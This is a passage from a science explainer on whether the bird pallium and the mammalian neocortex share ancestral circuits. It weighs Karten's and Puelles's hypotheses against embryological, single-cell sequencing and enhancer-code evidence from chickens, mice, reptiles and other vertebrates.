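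Briscoe takes the shared transcription factors as the core of an inherited cell type whose other properties changed in each lineage. This is reasonable but not settled, because squid and vertebrates share *Pax6* yet evolved camera eyes separately. Two lineages could likewise have used the same few control genes to build input neurons that their common ancestor lacked. This is less likely if they share a larger set of transcription factors, especially if those factors regulate one another in the same way in both animals, because each lineage would have had to recruit the whole set separately.

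Briscoe also extended Karten's hypothesis to the integrating station. Five transcription factors are especially active in both the chick mesopallium and the mouse's intratelencephalic neurons, cortical neurons that connect only to other parts of the cerebrum. The two populations were already known to have similar connections. In alligators, Briscoe found cells with the input and intratelencephalic markers in both the DVR and the cortex above it, where they form layers somewhat like those of the neocortex.

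The alligator result raises the same difficulty as the chicken result, because birds and crocodilians seem to have the same kinds of cell in both the DVR and the top of the pallium. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* points out that the evidence from Dugas-Ford and colleagues therefore does not contradict the embryologists. The input and output neurons of the neocortex might correspond to those of the bird hyperpallium and the turtle dorsal cortex, which both camps accept as relatives of the neocortex. The similar cells in the DVR would then need a separate explanation. They might be just as old, or the reptile lineage might have reused a developmental programme in a second part of the pallium.

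### Fibres in pigeons and owls

In 2020, Martin Stacho, Onur Güntürkün and colleagues found layers and columns in the sensory areas of the bird pallium by combining polarised-light images of pigeon and barn owl brains with tracers that followed local connections. Some fibres run outwards through the pallium, linking the stations of each small circuit, and others cross them at right angles, linking each circuit to its neighbours.

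This grid resembles the neocortex much more specifically than a chain of input, processing and output does, so it is better evidence for Karten's hypothesis. But the nidopallium caudolaterale, the bird's functional counterpart of the prefrontal cortex, lacks the grid. So even if birds and mammals inherited a sensory circuit from a common ancestor, that would not show where the circuits for planning came from.

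Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest that sensory areas have layers because they process maps. Signals from the eye, for example, arrive as a map in which neighbouring points of the scene activate neighbouring neurons. A brain that must analyse every point for edges, brightness and colour can keep the map intact by stacking several sheets of neurons, with connections running straight through the stack. If that is correct, layers and columns are useful to any animal that processes detailed maps, and selection might have produced them independently in birds and mammals. This weakens the case that both groups inherited them from a common ancestor but does not rule it out, since selection could also have preserved an ancestral arrangement for the same reason.

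Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the step from receiving to integrating in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*. They injected pigeons with a virus that spreads from neuron to neuron in the direction of the signals. After injections into the entopallium, the virus appeared in dense groups of neurons in the ventrolateral mesopallium, which is involved in recognising objects. After injections into the mesopallium, only scattered neurons in the entopallium contained it. The connections therefore run both ways, but mostly from the entopallium to the mesopallium, and some mesopallial neurons both receive signals from the entopallium and send signals back.

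Many of the connected mesopallial neurons contained the transcription factor SATB2. In mammals, this protein is active in the upper cortical layers and helps form neurons that connect different parts of the cortex. Lu and colleagues caution against direct comparison, because excitatory neurons containing SATB2 are not strongly conserved between birds and mammals, so the protein is weak evidence for matching the mesopallium to layers 2 and 3. The team also recorded from 16 neurons in the entopallium and 24 in the mesopallium. The mesopallial neurons responded to patches of the visual field that were more elongated than those of entopallial neurons but about the same size. In mammals, patches usually become larger from one visual area to the next. With so few neurons, from only two or three birds in each region, the lack of a size difference may not mean much.

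### Four divisions of the embryo

Early in development, the wall of the cerebrum is a thin sheet of dividing cells around a fluid-filled cavity. Most new excitatory neurons in the pallium travel outwards from this sheet, so they usually settle above where they formed. Anatomists can therefore divide the sheet into patches and trace each patch to the adult structure it produces. They recognise a patch by its position among its neighbours and by the genes active in it.

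Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, compared chick and mouse embryos, and in 2000 he and his colleagues proposed that the pallium has four divisions, in the same order in both animals. The ventral division borders the subpallium, and they distinguished it partly because the gene *Emx1* is inactive there but active in the rest of the embryonic pallium. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues, 2026) summarises the adult structures that this model assigns to each division.

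| Division of the pallium | Mammals | Birds | Turtles and lizards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial | Hippocampus | Hippocampal areas | Medial cortex |
| Dorsal | Neocortex | Hyperpallium | Dorsal cortex |
| Lateral | Claustrum and nearby insular region | Mesopallium | Lateral cortex |
| Ventral | Pallial part of the amygdala | Nidopallium and arcopallium | DVR |

In this model, the neocortex and most of the DVR come from different patches, separated by the lateral division. The model groups the entopallium and the arcopallium, which Karten matched with cortical layers, with the amygdala. It groups the mesopallium with the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the mammalian cortex. Puelles concluded that the neocortex and the DVR evolved independently.

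The mammalian neocortex and the avian hyperpallium both come from the dorsal pallium, and embryologists call them homologous "as a field". This means that they develop from the same inherited region of the embryo. It does not imply that any layer or area of one matches any part of the other. If the common ancestor's dorsal pallium was a simple sheet, mammals could have evolved the six layers of the neocortex, and birds the structure of the hyperpallium, independently.

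That makes field homology a fairly safe but limited claim. Dividing the pallium into four fields makes the match between birds and mammals more precise but does not extend it to cells or circuits. A biologist could accept every row of the table and still not know whether the ancestor's dorsal pallium contained a three-station circuit. Puelles's conclusion about the DVR goes further than his conclusion about the hyperpallium, because it also relies on the assumption that neurons from different embryonic fields cannot owe their similarity to the same ancestral cell type.

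### One continuous pallium?

Jarvis, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *Global View of the Functional Molecular Organization of the Avian Cerebrum*, questioned whether the hyperpallium and the DVR are separate. They compared the activity of 52 genes in 23 regions of the bird brain and grouped the regions by similarity. Three large populations of cells extended above, around and below the fluid-filled cavity, so that the upper pallium partly mirrored the lower. Genes that switch on when a bird perceives or does something were active in columns of neurons that crossed the boundaries between these populations, rather like the columns that cross the layers of the mammalian cortex.

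On this view, the same kinds of cell occur above and below the mesopallium, so it does not separate a cortex-like region above from an amygdala-like region below. The case for matching the DVR to the neocortex is as strong as the case for matching the hyperpallium to it. The group also found that, in bird embryos, the mesopallium and adjoining parts of the hyperpallium begin as continuous zones of gene activity and later fold into their mirrored positions. Duke Today (2013) reported that Jarvis and Karten both now thought vertebrate brains had more in common than not.

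The weakness of the continuum view is that adult regions can have similar gene activity without a common embryonic source. Neurons with similar functions may need similar genes, and 52 genes are a small sample of the many thousands in a genome. The embryonic evidence is more relevant to the disagreement with Puelles, but it concerns the mesopallium and its neighbours more than the nidopallium, where most sensory input arrives.

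Other anatomists think Puelles's model has too few divisions. A six-part version adds a dorsolateral division and a caudoventral one, which gives rise to the back of the DVR and the posterior part of the pallial amygdala. Jiménez and colleagues describe all three models as still under discussion. The genes they mapped in reptiles have fairly sharp expression boundaries in some places and overlap gradually in others, so a fixed number of divisions may be partly an idealisation.

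Jiménez and colleagues compared a red-eared slider turtle with a Madagascar ground gecko. Turtles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, so a feature shared by turtles and geckos probably existed in the ancestor of all living reptiles. Both animals had the same medial and lateral regions and a DVR with similar front and back parts. The researchers infer that these territories go back to the common ancestor of all amniotes. For the DVR, this inference relies heavily on its proposed match with the mammalian amygdala, because a comparison of two reptiles cannot establish what mammals inherited.

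The dorsal cortex, the supposed counterpart of the neocortex, was more variable. In the turtle, cells rich in the protein Satb1 lie towards the front, and many of the cells rich in Satb2 lie towards the back. In the gecko, comparable cells are stacked in two layers. In mammals, Satb1 marks neurons that receive signals from the thalamus, and Satb2 marks neurons that connect within the cerebrum. Two parts of the same circuit may therefore lie side by side in one reptile and on top of each other in another. This supports Karten's claim that a lineage can rearrange the same cells into very different shapes, which critics once found the hardest part of his argument to accept. However, this rearrangement happened within the dorsal division, and Karten's hypothesis requires a match between different divisions.

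### How either comparison can mislead

Similar wiring can evolve independently in different lineages. In both insects and vertebrates, fibres from smell-detecting neurons gather in small round clusters, each serving one kind of receptor. The two groups' receptor proteins belong to unrelated families, and many biologists think the arrangement arose separately because it is a good way to sort smells. The gecko's dorsal cortex sends fibres to several of the same targets as part of the mammalian hippocampal region, but Jiménez and colleagues note that this match does not establish homology on its own.

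Wiring can also change while the cells stay recognisably the same. In crocodilians, the inner front part of the DVR receives auditory signals from the thalamus, but the mesopallium, its closest match in birds by gene activity, does not receive them.

The DVR's connections also resemble those of the amygdala, which is a further problem for Karten. The lateral nucleus of the mammalian amygdala receives sensory signals from the thalamus, and the basal nuclei send signals out. Jiménez and colleagues match the lateral nucleus with the front of the reptile DVR and the basal nuclei with the back. They also cite experiments in which damage to the amygdala region of lizards and crocodilians disrupted escape and freezing when the animals were threatened, as amygdala damage does in mammals. Because the neocortex and the amygdala both have parts that receive input and parts that send output, a comparison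 of wiring must show that the DVR resembles the neocortex more closely than it resembles the amygdala.

Embryonic position can correctly identify a body part's ancestry but be a poor guide to its function or structure. In mammals, two of the small bones that carry sound through the middle ear grow from the part of the embryo that forms the jaw joint in birds and other reptiles. The ventral pallium could likewise have produced an amygdala in one lineage and something much more like a cortex in another.

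Embryonic position can even mislead about which parts correspond. The three fingers of a bird's wing grow in the second, third and fourth positions of the embryonic hand, but the fossil ancestors of birds seem to have kept the first, second and third fingers. Many biologists explain the mismatch by supposing that the programmes for making particular fingers shifted by one position. A programme for making a kind of neuron might similarly move from one division of the pallium to another. In that case, Puelles would be right about where the DVR comes from, and Karten would still be right that its cells get their character from the same ancestral programme as those of the neocortex.

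### What would refute each hypothesis

Karten's hypothesis would fail if the receiving, integrating and output neurons of the DVR consistently resembled neurons of the amygdala and claustrum more than those of the neocortex, particularly in the transcription factors that determine a cell's identity. Markers that are active in both the neocortex and the amygdala cannot settle this. *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues* comes closer to a fair test, because it selected six genes that are active in the deep layers of the mouse neocortex and much less active in the amygdala. The chick versions had divergent patterns, which counts against a simple match between the deep layers and the arcopallium. The result is not decisive, because two of the six genes do not encode transcription factors, and Briscoe found that genes that don't encode them differ even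 between the input cells of chicks and mice.

If birds and mammals inherited their input cells from a common ancestor, turtles should have inherited them too. In Chinese softshell turtles, *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* detected seven of eight cortical layer markers but found no activity of the layer 4 marker *Rorb* at any of the embryonic stages examined. Dugas-Ford and colleagues did find *Rorb* activity in the turtle they studied. The species may differ, or the gene may become active only later in development. If better evidence confirmed that turtles lack the distinctive features of input cells, Karten's supporters would have to explain why this branch of reptiles lost them.

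Puelles's hypothesis can be tested more directly by labelling dividing cells in one part of an embryo and finding out where their descendants settle. If many excitatory neurons of the neocortex came from the ventral division in mammals, or much of the nidopallium came from the dorsal division in birds, his account of the two structures would be wrong. Some supporters of Karten's view have proposed that such neurons migrate into the mammalian neocortex from the region corresponding to the DVR. Experiments have shown large numbers of inhibitory neurons moving sideways into the cortex from the subpallium, but no comparable movement that would supply most of its excitatory neurons. Hardly anyone has done these labelling experiments in reptiles, as Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge.

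His further conclusion, that the similar circuits evolved independently, could be wrong even if he is right about every embryonic boundary. It would be refuted by evidence that the DVR and the neocortex both use a developmental programme for particular neurons that their common ancestor already used for the same neurons. The continuum view would be hard to defend if the upper and lower populations that look alike in adult birds came from separate patches of the embryo and became similar only as they matured. Researchers can now test this by tracking the birth and gene activity of individual cells.

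## What birth order, cell types and gene switches show

Single-cell sequencing measures gene activity in thousands of individual cells by counting the RNA copies each cell has made of its genes. Researchers then group cells with similar activity into clusters, treat each cluster as a cell type, and look for its closest match in another species.

Earlier methods averaged gene activity over whole pieces of tissue. *From sauropsids to mammals and back* (2015) describes one such comparison, in which Belgard and colleagues measured the activity of 5,130 genes in adult chickens and mice and found a weak similarity between the nidopallium and layer 4 of the neocortex. A piece of nidopallium contains many kinds of neuron, so an average could hide a close match in one of them.

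In 2018 Maria Tosches and colleagues sequenced single cells from the pallium of turtles and lizards. The inhibitory neurons matched those of mammals well, as Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*. The excitatory neurons had no clear counterparts in mammals, although some in the turtle resembled neurons in the upper layers of the neocortex and others resembled those in the deep layers. In 2021 Colquitt and colleagues found that neurons in small brain regions that songbirds use to learn their songs resembled particular neocortical neurons but came from a different part of the embryo.

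In February 2025, *Science* published three studies of chickens. One determined when neurons formed, another catalogued the cell types of the whole pallium, and the third compared enhancers, the stretches of DNA that switch genes on.

### The order in which neurons form

Neurons do not divide once formed, so researchers can label them by birth date. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) injected embryos with EdU, a chemical that cells build into new DNA before they divide. Neurons that form soon after the injection keep the label, while cells that go on dividing dilute it. The team injected chick embryos on day 4, 6 or 8 of incubation, near the start, middle and end of the period when the pallium makes neurons, and later recorded where the labelled neurons had settled.

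The group reasoned that if birds and mammals had inherited the three-station sensory circuit, its neurons should form in the same order in both. They compared the chick with the well-studied mouse and a Madagascar ground gecko.

| Structure | Order in which neurons form |
|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Output neurons before receiving neurons; integrating neurons last |
| Chick DVR, visual pathway | Receiving neurons first; the last neurons stay outside the sensory circuit |
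| Chick DVR, auditory area (Field L) | Most neurons late |
| Chick hyperpallium | Most neurons in the middle and late stages, with no fixed order among the stations |
| Gecko DVR | Receiving neurons first |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Output neurons first |

The gecko results fit Puelles's scheme, in which the DVR of one reptile corresponds to the DVR of another and the dorsal cortex corresponds to the neocortex. These results are also the least secure, because the team had only three gecko embryos labelled early, three in the middle and two late, and so ran no statistical tests. The pattern was also less sharp in the dorsal cortex than in the DVR.

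However, birth order may be a poor guide to ancestry, and the table gives two reasons for doubt. The entopallium and Field L both lie in the nidopallium and receive signals from the thalamus, but the neurons of the entopallium form early and most of those in Field L form late. Either these visual and auditory regions arose separately, or a region can keep its function while the timing of neuron formation changes.

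The other reason is the hyperpallium, which grows from the dorsal pallium, as do the neocortex and the gecko's dorsal cortex. If mice and geckos both make output neurons first, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor did too, and that the lineage leading to birds lost this order. The timing would then have changed within a structure whose embryonic origin Puelles and his supporters do not dispute.

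### Which early neurons match

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues next compared gene activity in neurons that had formed at equivalent times. They labelled chicks on embryonic day 4 and mice on day 12, waited 11 days, then isolated the labelled cells and sequenced them. This gave 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons, from three animals of each species. They merged the two sets, used a computer to group the cells into clusters by similarity, and counted a cluster as specific to one species if more than 85 per cent of its cells came from that species. Four of the six excitatory clusters were specific to one species, two to the chick and two to the mouse, but none of the four inhibitory clusters was specific to either.

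One type of excitatory neuron in the chick, found mainly in the mesopallium, did have a clear match in the mouse. It resembles intratelencephalic neurons, which connect only within the cerebrum, in the deep layers of the mouse cortex and the region around the claustrum.

A cluster found only in the mouse may be older than mammals. The mouse data included Cajal-Retzius cells, which help organise the layers of the growing cortex, and the team found none in the chick pallium. Columbia University's *Not So Different, You and I* reports that a comparison of several vertebrates, including salamanders and fish, indicates that these cells existed early in vertebrate evolution. If the chick really lacks them, its ancestors probably lost them.

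The sequencing experiment also tested Karten's hypothesis less directly than it may seem. In mice, most neurons of layers 2 to 4 form later than the ones the team labelled. The experiment therefore compared early neurons of the chick entopallium mostly with mouse neurons from the deep layers, whereas Karten matches entopallial neurons with layer 4. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues partly made up for this by checking the chick neurons for genes typical of each cortical layer. Some of these genes were active, but no chick cluster had the full combination found in any cortical cell type. The group also argues that comparisons of adult brains, which include neurons formed at every stage, give the same overall result.

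The dividing cells that produce the neurons also differ. A single stem cell in the mouse's dorsal pallium can generate every kind of excitatory neuron in the cortical circuit. The chick needs at least two stem cells in different places, one for the entopallium and surrounding nidopallium and another for the arcopallium. Mice also have many intermediate progenitors, cells that multiply the number of neurons by dividing again before they mature. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear equivalent in young chick embryos, but the cell-type study published alongside theirs found one at later stages, so this difference may be only one of timing.

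### A model of circuits that grow differently

If birds and mammals build their circuits so differently, why do the circuits work so similarly? Rueda-Alaña and colleagues approached this with a mathematical model in which networks of simulated neurons grow at the rates measured in each species. The activity of each neuron depends on that of its neighbours:

activity of neuron *i* = φ(sum over all *j* of *J*ᵢⱼ × activity of neuron *j*)

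Here *J*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and φ is a curve that levels off when the input is large. The eigenvalues of *J*, numbers that describe how patterns of activity grow or fade, form a disc that widens as the network gains neurons. A disturbance dies away while the disc's radius is below 1, but once the radius exceeds 1, the network generates its own irregular activity, similar to the spontaneous activity physiologists record in embryonic brains. The chick and mouse networks reached this point in a similar way and with similar connection strengths.

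The team also calculated each network's spectral energy, which rises as the connections become more random. This energy was generally highest when every region followed its real timetable, and lower when the researchers swapped the three timetables among the regions. They infer that both lineages converged under the same functional demands.

The model is weak evidence for separate origins. It connects any two neurons with a probability of 0.6 and gives the connections random strengths, which tend to be larger within regions. It therefore lacks the ordered path from receiving to integrating to output neurons, which is the similarity in dispute. Three timetables can be arranged in only six ways, so the real arrangement would rank first by chance one time in six in each species. The same demands would also act on an inherited circuit, so although the model makes convergence more plausible, it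 doesn't count against inheritance.

### A catalogue of the chicken pallium

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, surveyed neurons from adult and embryonic chickens. Their 2024 preprint reports 91,829 cells from five adults and 142,429 from embryos at eight stages between day 6 and day 19. They divided the adult neurons into 46 main types and used three methods to match them with cells from mice and green anole lizards.

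Nearly every type of inhibitory neuron in the chicken had a counterpart in the mouse, although their numbers and positions had changed. One group that is plentiful in mammals made up only about 6 per cent of the chicken's inhibitory neurons. Another sits in a small nucleus of the amygdala in mammals but has spread throughout the pallium in birds. *Molecular and cellular evolution of the amygdala across species* (2023) had found a similar contrast in a narrower comparison, where matches were consistent for the chicken's inhibitory neurons and less so for its excitatory neurons.

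Some excitatory neurons have also changed little. The chicken has close equivalents of cells in the dentate gyrus and CA3, two parts of the mammalian hippocampus. Excitatory neurons can evidently stay recognisable for 320 million years, and the methods can detect such similarity, so poor matches elsewhere in the pallium are more informative.

In the mesopallium, one type closely matched the main cell type of the claustrum, as Puelles's scheme predicts. Another matched both layer 6b, the deepest layer of the mammalian cortex, and a group of neurons in the turtle's dorsal cortex. Others resembled layer 6 neurons that send signals to the thalamus. This last match is curious because mesopallial neurons mostly connect within the cerebrum. Shared function can't easily explain why cells with different targets are alike, so their likeness may be a better sign of common ancestry than a likeness between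 cells that do the same job. The preprint described a "previously unknown homology" between the mesopallium and the deep layers. The published abstract describes the gene activity only as "akin to" that of the claustrum and deep layers, which is a claim about resemblance, not ancestry.

The results did not support Karten's best-known match, between layer 4 and the parts of the nidopallium that receive signals from the thalamus, including the entopallium. The main cell type in those parts most resembled neurons of the piriform cortex that receive signals about smell. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that birds may have adapted old smell-processing neurons to handle other senses. The output neurons of the arcopallium resembled both amygdala neurons and the output neurons of layer 5, which gives some support to both sides of the debate.

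### Two regions that become alike

Zaremba and colleagues confirmed that the adult hyperpallium and nidopallium are similar, as Erich Jarvis and his colleagues had observed when they proposed their continuum view. Several types of adult neuron occur in both regions and are almost impossible to tell apart by region. The preprint identifies 12,595 stretches of DNA that are more accessible in some cell types than in others, but none that differed significantly between hyperpallial and nidopallial neurons of the same type.

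The two regions have separate lineages in the embryo. When Zaremba and colleagues sequenced the upper and lower halves of the developing pallium separately, hardly any cells from one half grouped with the lineage of the other. The gene activity of the two lineages became more similar as the embryos grew, but this convergence was still incomplete by day 19, just before hatching. The researchers think it finishes soon after hatching, perhaps because the chick's senses suddenly receive much more input.

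So the continuum view is right about adult birds but probably wrong about why the regions are alike. Its critics had anticipated this. In 2013, *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* reported other researchers' proposal that the two regions had separately recruited similar developmental programmes. A year later, *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* suggested that the shared gene activity might reflect shared function.

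The finding complicates all attempts to trace ancestry through adult cells. If two regions of one brain can develop the same gene activity from different starting points, perhaps a bird and a mammal can too. The analogy is limited because the hyperpallium and nidopallium of one chicken share a genome, so any gene programme available to one is available to the other, and switching it on in a second region may take little change. Two lineages that separated 320 million years ago would have to evolve the same programme separately, unless both had inherited it.

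### Reading the gene switches

Hecker and colleagues compared enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control gene activity. Cells keep most of their DNA tightly packed, but the enhancers they are using lie open, and sequencing can detect which stretches are open in each cell. Over hundreds of millions of years, an enhancer's letters can change a great deal, but the combination of short sites where transcription factors attach often lasts. Hecker and colleagues call this combination the enhancer code.

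To read the codes, the researchers trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to predict which type of cell an open stretch of DNA came from based on its sequence. They trained two networks on mouse data, two on human data and one on chicken data, and used them to build three measures of similarity. One measure depends on how a network trained on one species classifies the DNA of another. The researchers gave the mouse and human networks the 100 open stretches most specific to each type of chicken cell. Another compares which DNA letters each network used to recognise a cell type.

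They tested the second approach on an enhancer used by microglia, the brain's immune cells. All five networks relied on many of the same DNA letters, though each was trained on different data. They then altered the enhancer letter by letter in mouse cells, and its activity fell when they damaged the sites the networks had identified.

Inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells had very similar codes in birds and mammals. Excitatory neurons were less alike. Their closest match was between the mesopallium and the deep layers of the neocortex, a result that appears in both the preprint and the published abstract. The preprint's abstract also matched the hyperpallium and nidopallium with the upper layers. The published abstract omits this and describes excitatory neurons only as having "varying degrees of similarity", so the upper-layer match is best treated as provisional.

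Enhancer codes are closer to the evidence Gould thought most telling, a shared programme rather than shared materials. But they are not independent of gene activity, because the transcription factors active in a cell help determine which enhancers are open. If birds and mammals had recruited the same factors separately, comparisons of enhancer codes and of gene activity would both show a match.

### Why the papers seem to disagree

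All three papers find that inhibitory neurons have changed little and that most excitatory neurons outside the hippocampus have changed a lot. They also match the mesopallium with deep parts of the mammalian cortex. Despite these shared findings, the first paper's title refers to "convergence" and the third's to "similarities".

Much of this depends on the definition of homology. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that an inherited circuit must develop from the same part of the embryo by an equivalent process. They classify cells with the same gene activity but different developmental origins as convergent. By that rule, the match between the mesopallium and layer 6 is convergence, however close it is, because Puelles's scheme assigns the two to different divisions of the pallium. A biologist who defines cell types by their gene activity could call the same match homology.

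The results also depend on the animals' age. Zaremba and colleagues found that in embryos the nidopallium most resembled the developing amygdala, piriform cortex and entorhinal cortex (a region next to the hippocampus), roughly as Puelles would predict. The resemblance was much less clear in adults. Hecker and colleagues studied hatched chicks, in which the hyperpallium and nidopallium had already become alike.

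| Bird region | Karten's hypothesis | Puelles's hypothesis | Zaremba and colleagues, adult gene activity | Hecker and colleagues, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesopallium | Layers 2 and 3 | Claustrum and nearby insular region | Claustrum, layers 6 and 6b | Deep layers |
| Entopallium | Layer 4 | Amygdala | Piriform cortex | Layer 4 (gene activity) |
| Rest of the nidopallium | Layers 2 and 3 | Amygdala | Weak matches with several areas | Upper layers |
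| Arcopallium | Layers 5 and 6 | Amygdala | Amygdala, also layer 5 | No separate match |
| Hyperpallium | Neocortex | Neocortex | Layers 4 and 5 for one part, weakly | Upper layers |

The disagreement about the entopallium is harder to explain. Both groups measured gene activity in chickens after hatching, yet they reached different answers about the cell type on which Karten's hypothesis most depends. This may be partly because they sorted cells at different levels of detail. Hecker and colleagues sorted the excitatory neurons among 23,179 chicken cells into eight clusters, whereas Zaremba and colleagues had four times as many cells and distinguished 120 excitatory clusters. A broad cluster might match layer 4 because of some of its cells, while a narrower group within it matches something else. Neither match is secure until someone runs both datasets through the same analysis.

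### Can an inherited circuit develop differently?

The main objection to Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' conclusion is that inherited structures can come to develop in new ways, which biologists call developmental system drift. Selection acts on how well the finished structure works, so the process that builds it can change as long as the result stays much the same. Fruit flies, for example, lay out all their body segments at nearly the same time, while many other insects add most of theirs one after another from front to back, yet biologists don't conclude that flies evolved segments separately. A brain circuit might also persist through a change in the order in which it is built.

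Rueda-Alaña and colleagues describe an alternative in which the common ancestor already had the circuit, and selection preserved it because it was useful, even as the way it developed changed. They admit that their methods cannot rule this out but think separate evolution is the simpler explanation.

Their reply is based on evidence from the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and helps to coordinate movement. Two of the same researchers dated the birth of its neurons in several amniotes and found a tightly conserved order, so the method can recognise an inherited circuit. The group adds that, to its knowledge, no brain circuit that biologists currently regard as homologous differs so much in its development between species.

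The cerebellum shows that a circuit's development can stay fixed for 320 million years, but one case doesn't show that it must. Researchers have dated neurons in this way in few other circuits across amniotes, so the lack of a known exception is weaker evidence than it would be after a wide search. The neocortex and the hyperpallium also differ strongly in timing, yet they still count as inherited from the same embryonic region.

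A more persuasive part of the argument is that the neurons differ in several ways at once, including where they form, the order in which they form, the stem cells they come from and their gene activity. It is less likely that all of these drifted than that one did. How much less likely is hard to judge, because the changes may not be independent. If a lineage began to build its circuit from a different part of the embryo, the circuit might also take on that part's stem cells and timing.

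Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also note that nobody has described a three-station circuit in amphibians, and that later research failed to confirm an early report of one in fish. This is evidence against the first vertebrates having the circuit. It is little evidence about whether the ancestor of amniotes had it, because the circuit could have evolved after that ancestor's lineage split from that of amphibians.

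Marco Grillo, a member of the group, compares the bird and mammal circuits to the wings of birds and bats. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), he says the route to the similar result "from an embryological standpoint was radically different". The comparison supports his case less than he intends, because although birds and bats evolved wings separately, both wings grow from limb buds, and this early development is one of the clearest signs of what they have in common.

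### How far undisputed relatives diverge

If birds and mammals had inherited their excitatory neurons from a common ancestor, those neurons would still have diverged over time. One way to judge by how much is to look at the mammalian neocortex, whose common origin nobody doubts. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2026), in *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization*, compared the primary visual cortex of the mouse with that of the grey short-tailed opossum, a marsupial. The two lineages separated 160 to 180 million years ago, about half as long ago as those of birds and mammals.

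Researchers sequenced 32,764 cells from two opossums. Most inhibitory types matched those of mice well, as did the layer 5 and layer 6 neurons that send signals out of the cortex. The intratelencephalic neurons matched less well. In mice, these neurons fall into fairly distinct groups by layer, but in opossums they blend into one another, and the genes that mark the layers in mice were not reliable markers in opossums. The researchers divided the opossum's intratelencephalic neurons into four groups. One corresponded to the neurons of mouse layer 4 and another to the intratelencephalic neurons of mouse layer 6. The other two, including the group that lies where mice have layers 2 and 3, had no consistent counterpart.

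Layers 2 and 3 are also where Karten looked for relatives of the bird's integrating neurons. If neurons in these layers are hard to match even between two mammals, a poor match between a mouse and a chicken doesn't show that the bird and mammal neurons arose separately. This argument is weaker for the receiving neurons, because layer 4 remained recognisable in the opossum. Matching the entopallium with layer 4 means supposing that most of the resemblance was lost over another 150 million years or so. That is possible, but the comparison with the opossum gives no reason to expect it.

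Inherited inhibitory neurons can also change in number. Those containing the protein parvalbumin make up nearly half of the inhibitory neurons in the opossum's visual cortex and about 35 per cent in the mouse's. Gorzek and Trachtenberg warn that comparing two living species cannot show which one changed, and that the two cannot represent all marsupials and placentals.

He, Streelman and Qiu (2026), in *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, compared a much wider range of animals. They combined published data on 300,905 forebrain cells from eleven vertebrates, ranging from the lamprey, a jawless fish, to humans. Genes duplicate and disappear during evolution, so a gene in one species often has several relatives in a distantly related species, or none. The researchers grouped related genes into 5,419 sets, averaged the activity within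 each set, and compared cells by these averages.

Even after some 500 million years of evolution, cells of the same broad type generally differed less between species than cells of different types. Inhibitory neurons grouped by type before they grouped by species. This suggests that most of the change in vertebrate forebrains has happened within old cell types, and that few types are entirely new. The bird nidopallium and hyperpallium again grouped together, close to cells from the front of the DVR in other reptiles, while the mesopallium and entopallium were nearby but separate.

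This supports a common stock of cell types but does little to settle the dispute about circuits. A chicken's excitatory neurons unsurprisingly resemble a mouse's excitatory neurons more than a mouse's immune cells, which is compatible with both Karten's hypothesis and Puelles's. Averaging over gene families also tends to obscure the differences that would separate layer 4 from the piriform cortex.

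### How the researchers score Karten and Puelles

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude, contrary to Karten, that the receiving, integrating and output stations evolved separately in birds and mammals, as Puelles had argued from embryos. Zaremba's 2025 thesis, *Development and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in amniotes*, is more qualified. It reports that the matches proposed on the basis of circuits were "largely unsupported by my observations", while those based on embryonic origin were better supported. These conclusions are not wholly independent, because Fernando García-Moreno was the senior author of the first study and a joint supervisor of Zaremba and colleagues' study, and his group had already argued that homologous cells must share a developmental history.

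The evidence also contradicts parts of Puelles's scheme. Zaremba describes a mosaic in which some excitatory types have survived in different divisions of the pallium and others have changed so much that they are hard to recognize. Chickens have four main lineages of excitatory neurons, but the boundaries differ slightly from those in the scheme. One part of the hyperpallium contains mesopallial cells and develops from the same lineage as they do. At the back of the brain, the medial and ventral divisions seem to merge.

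Hecker and colleagues also present their matches as a departure from existing models. The mesopallium is the clearest problem for both camps. Puelles's match with the claustrum holds for one mesopallial cell type, but much of the rest looks like layer 6, which neither camp predicted. Zaremba and colleagues propose in a preprint that the mesopallium corresponds to the neurons that form earliest in several divisions of the mammalian pallium, since the claustrum and the deepest cortical layers both form early. The birth dates only partly fit this proposal. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that the chick's mesopallium produces neurons throughout the period they studied, and that its lower part produces most of its neurons in the middle of that period.

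## What the common ancestor passed on

If the brains of mammals, birds, other reptiles, amphibians and fish all have a feature, a single origin in a distant ancestor is a simpler explanation than five separate origins. In that case, the early amniote from which crows and apes descend very probably had the feature too.

A feature found only in mammals and birds is harder to interpret. A single origin would require one gain and three losses (in crocodilians, in turtles, and in lizards and snakes), compared with two gains for separate origins. Separate origins therefore require fewer changes, but this favours them only slightly, because features are often easier to lose than to gain.

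Lampreys, which are jawless fish, extend the comparison further back in time. Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022), in *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, date the split between lampreys and the line leading to mammals to about 560 million years ago, though other estimates range from 515 to 645 million. Anything that lampreys and mice both inherited from their common ancestor is therefore older than jaws, limbs and lungs. Living lampreys, like living lizards, are not ancestors of mammals.

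Neural circuits can last that long. Lampreys breathe by pumping water over their gills and mammals by moving air in and out of their lungs, but in both, a small network of excitatory neurons in the brainstem sets the rhythm. Breathing stops if experimenters inactivate this network.

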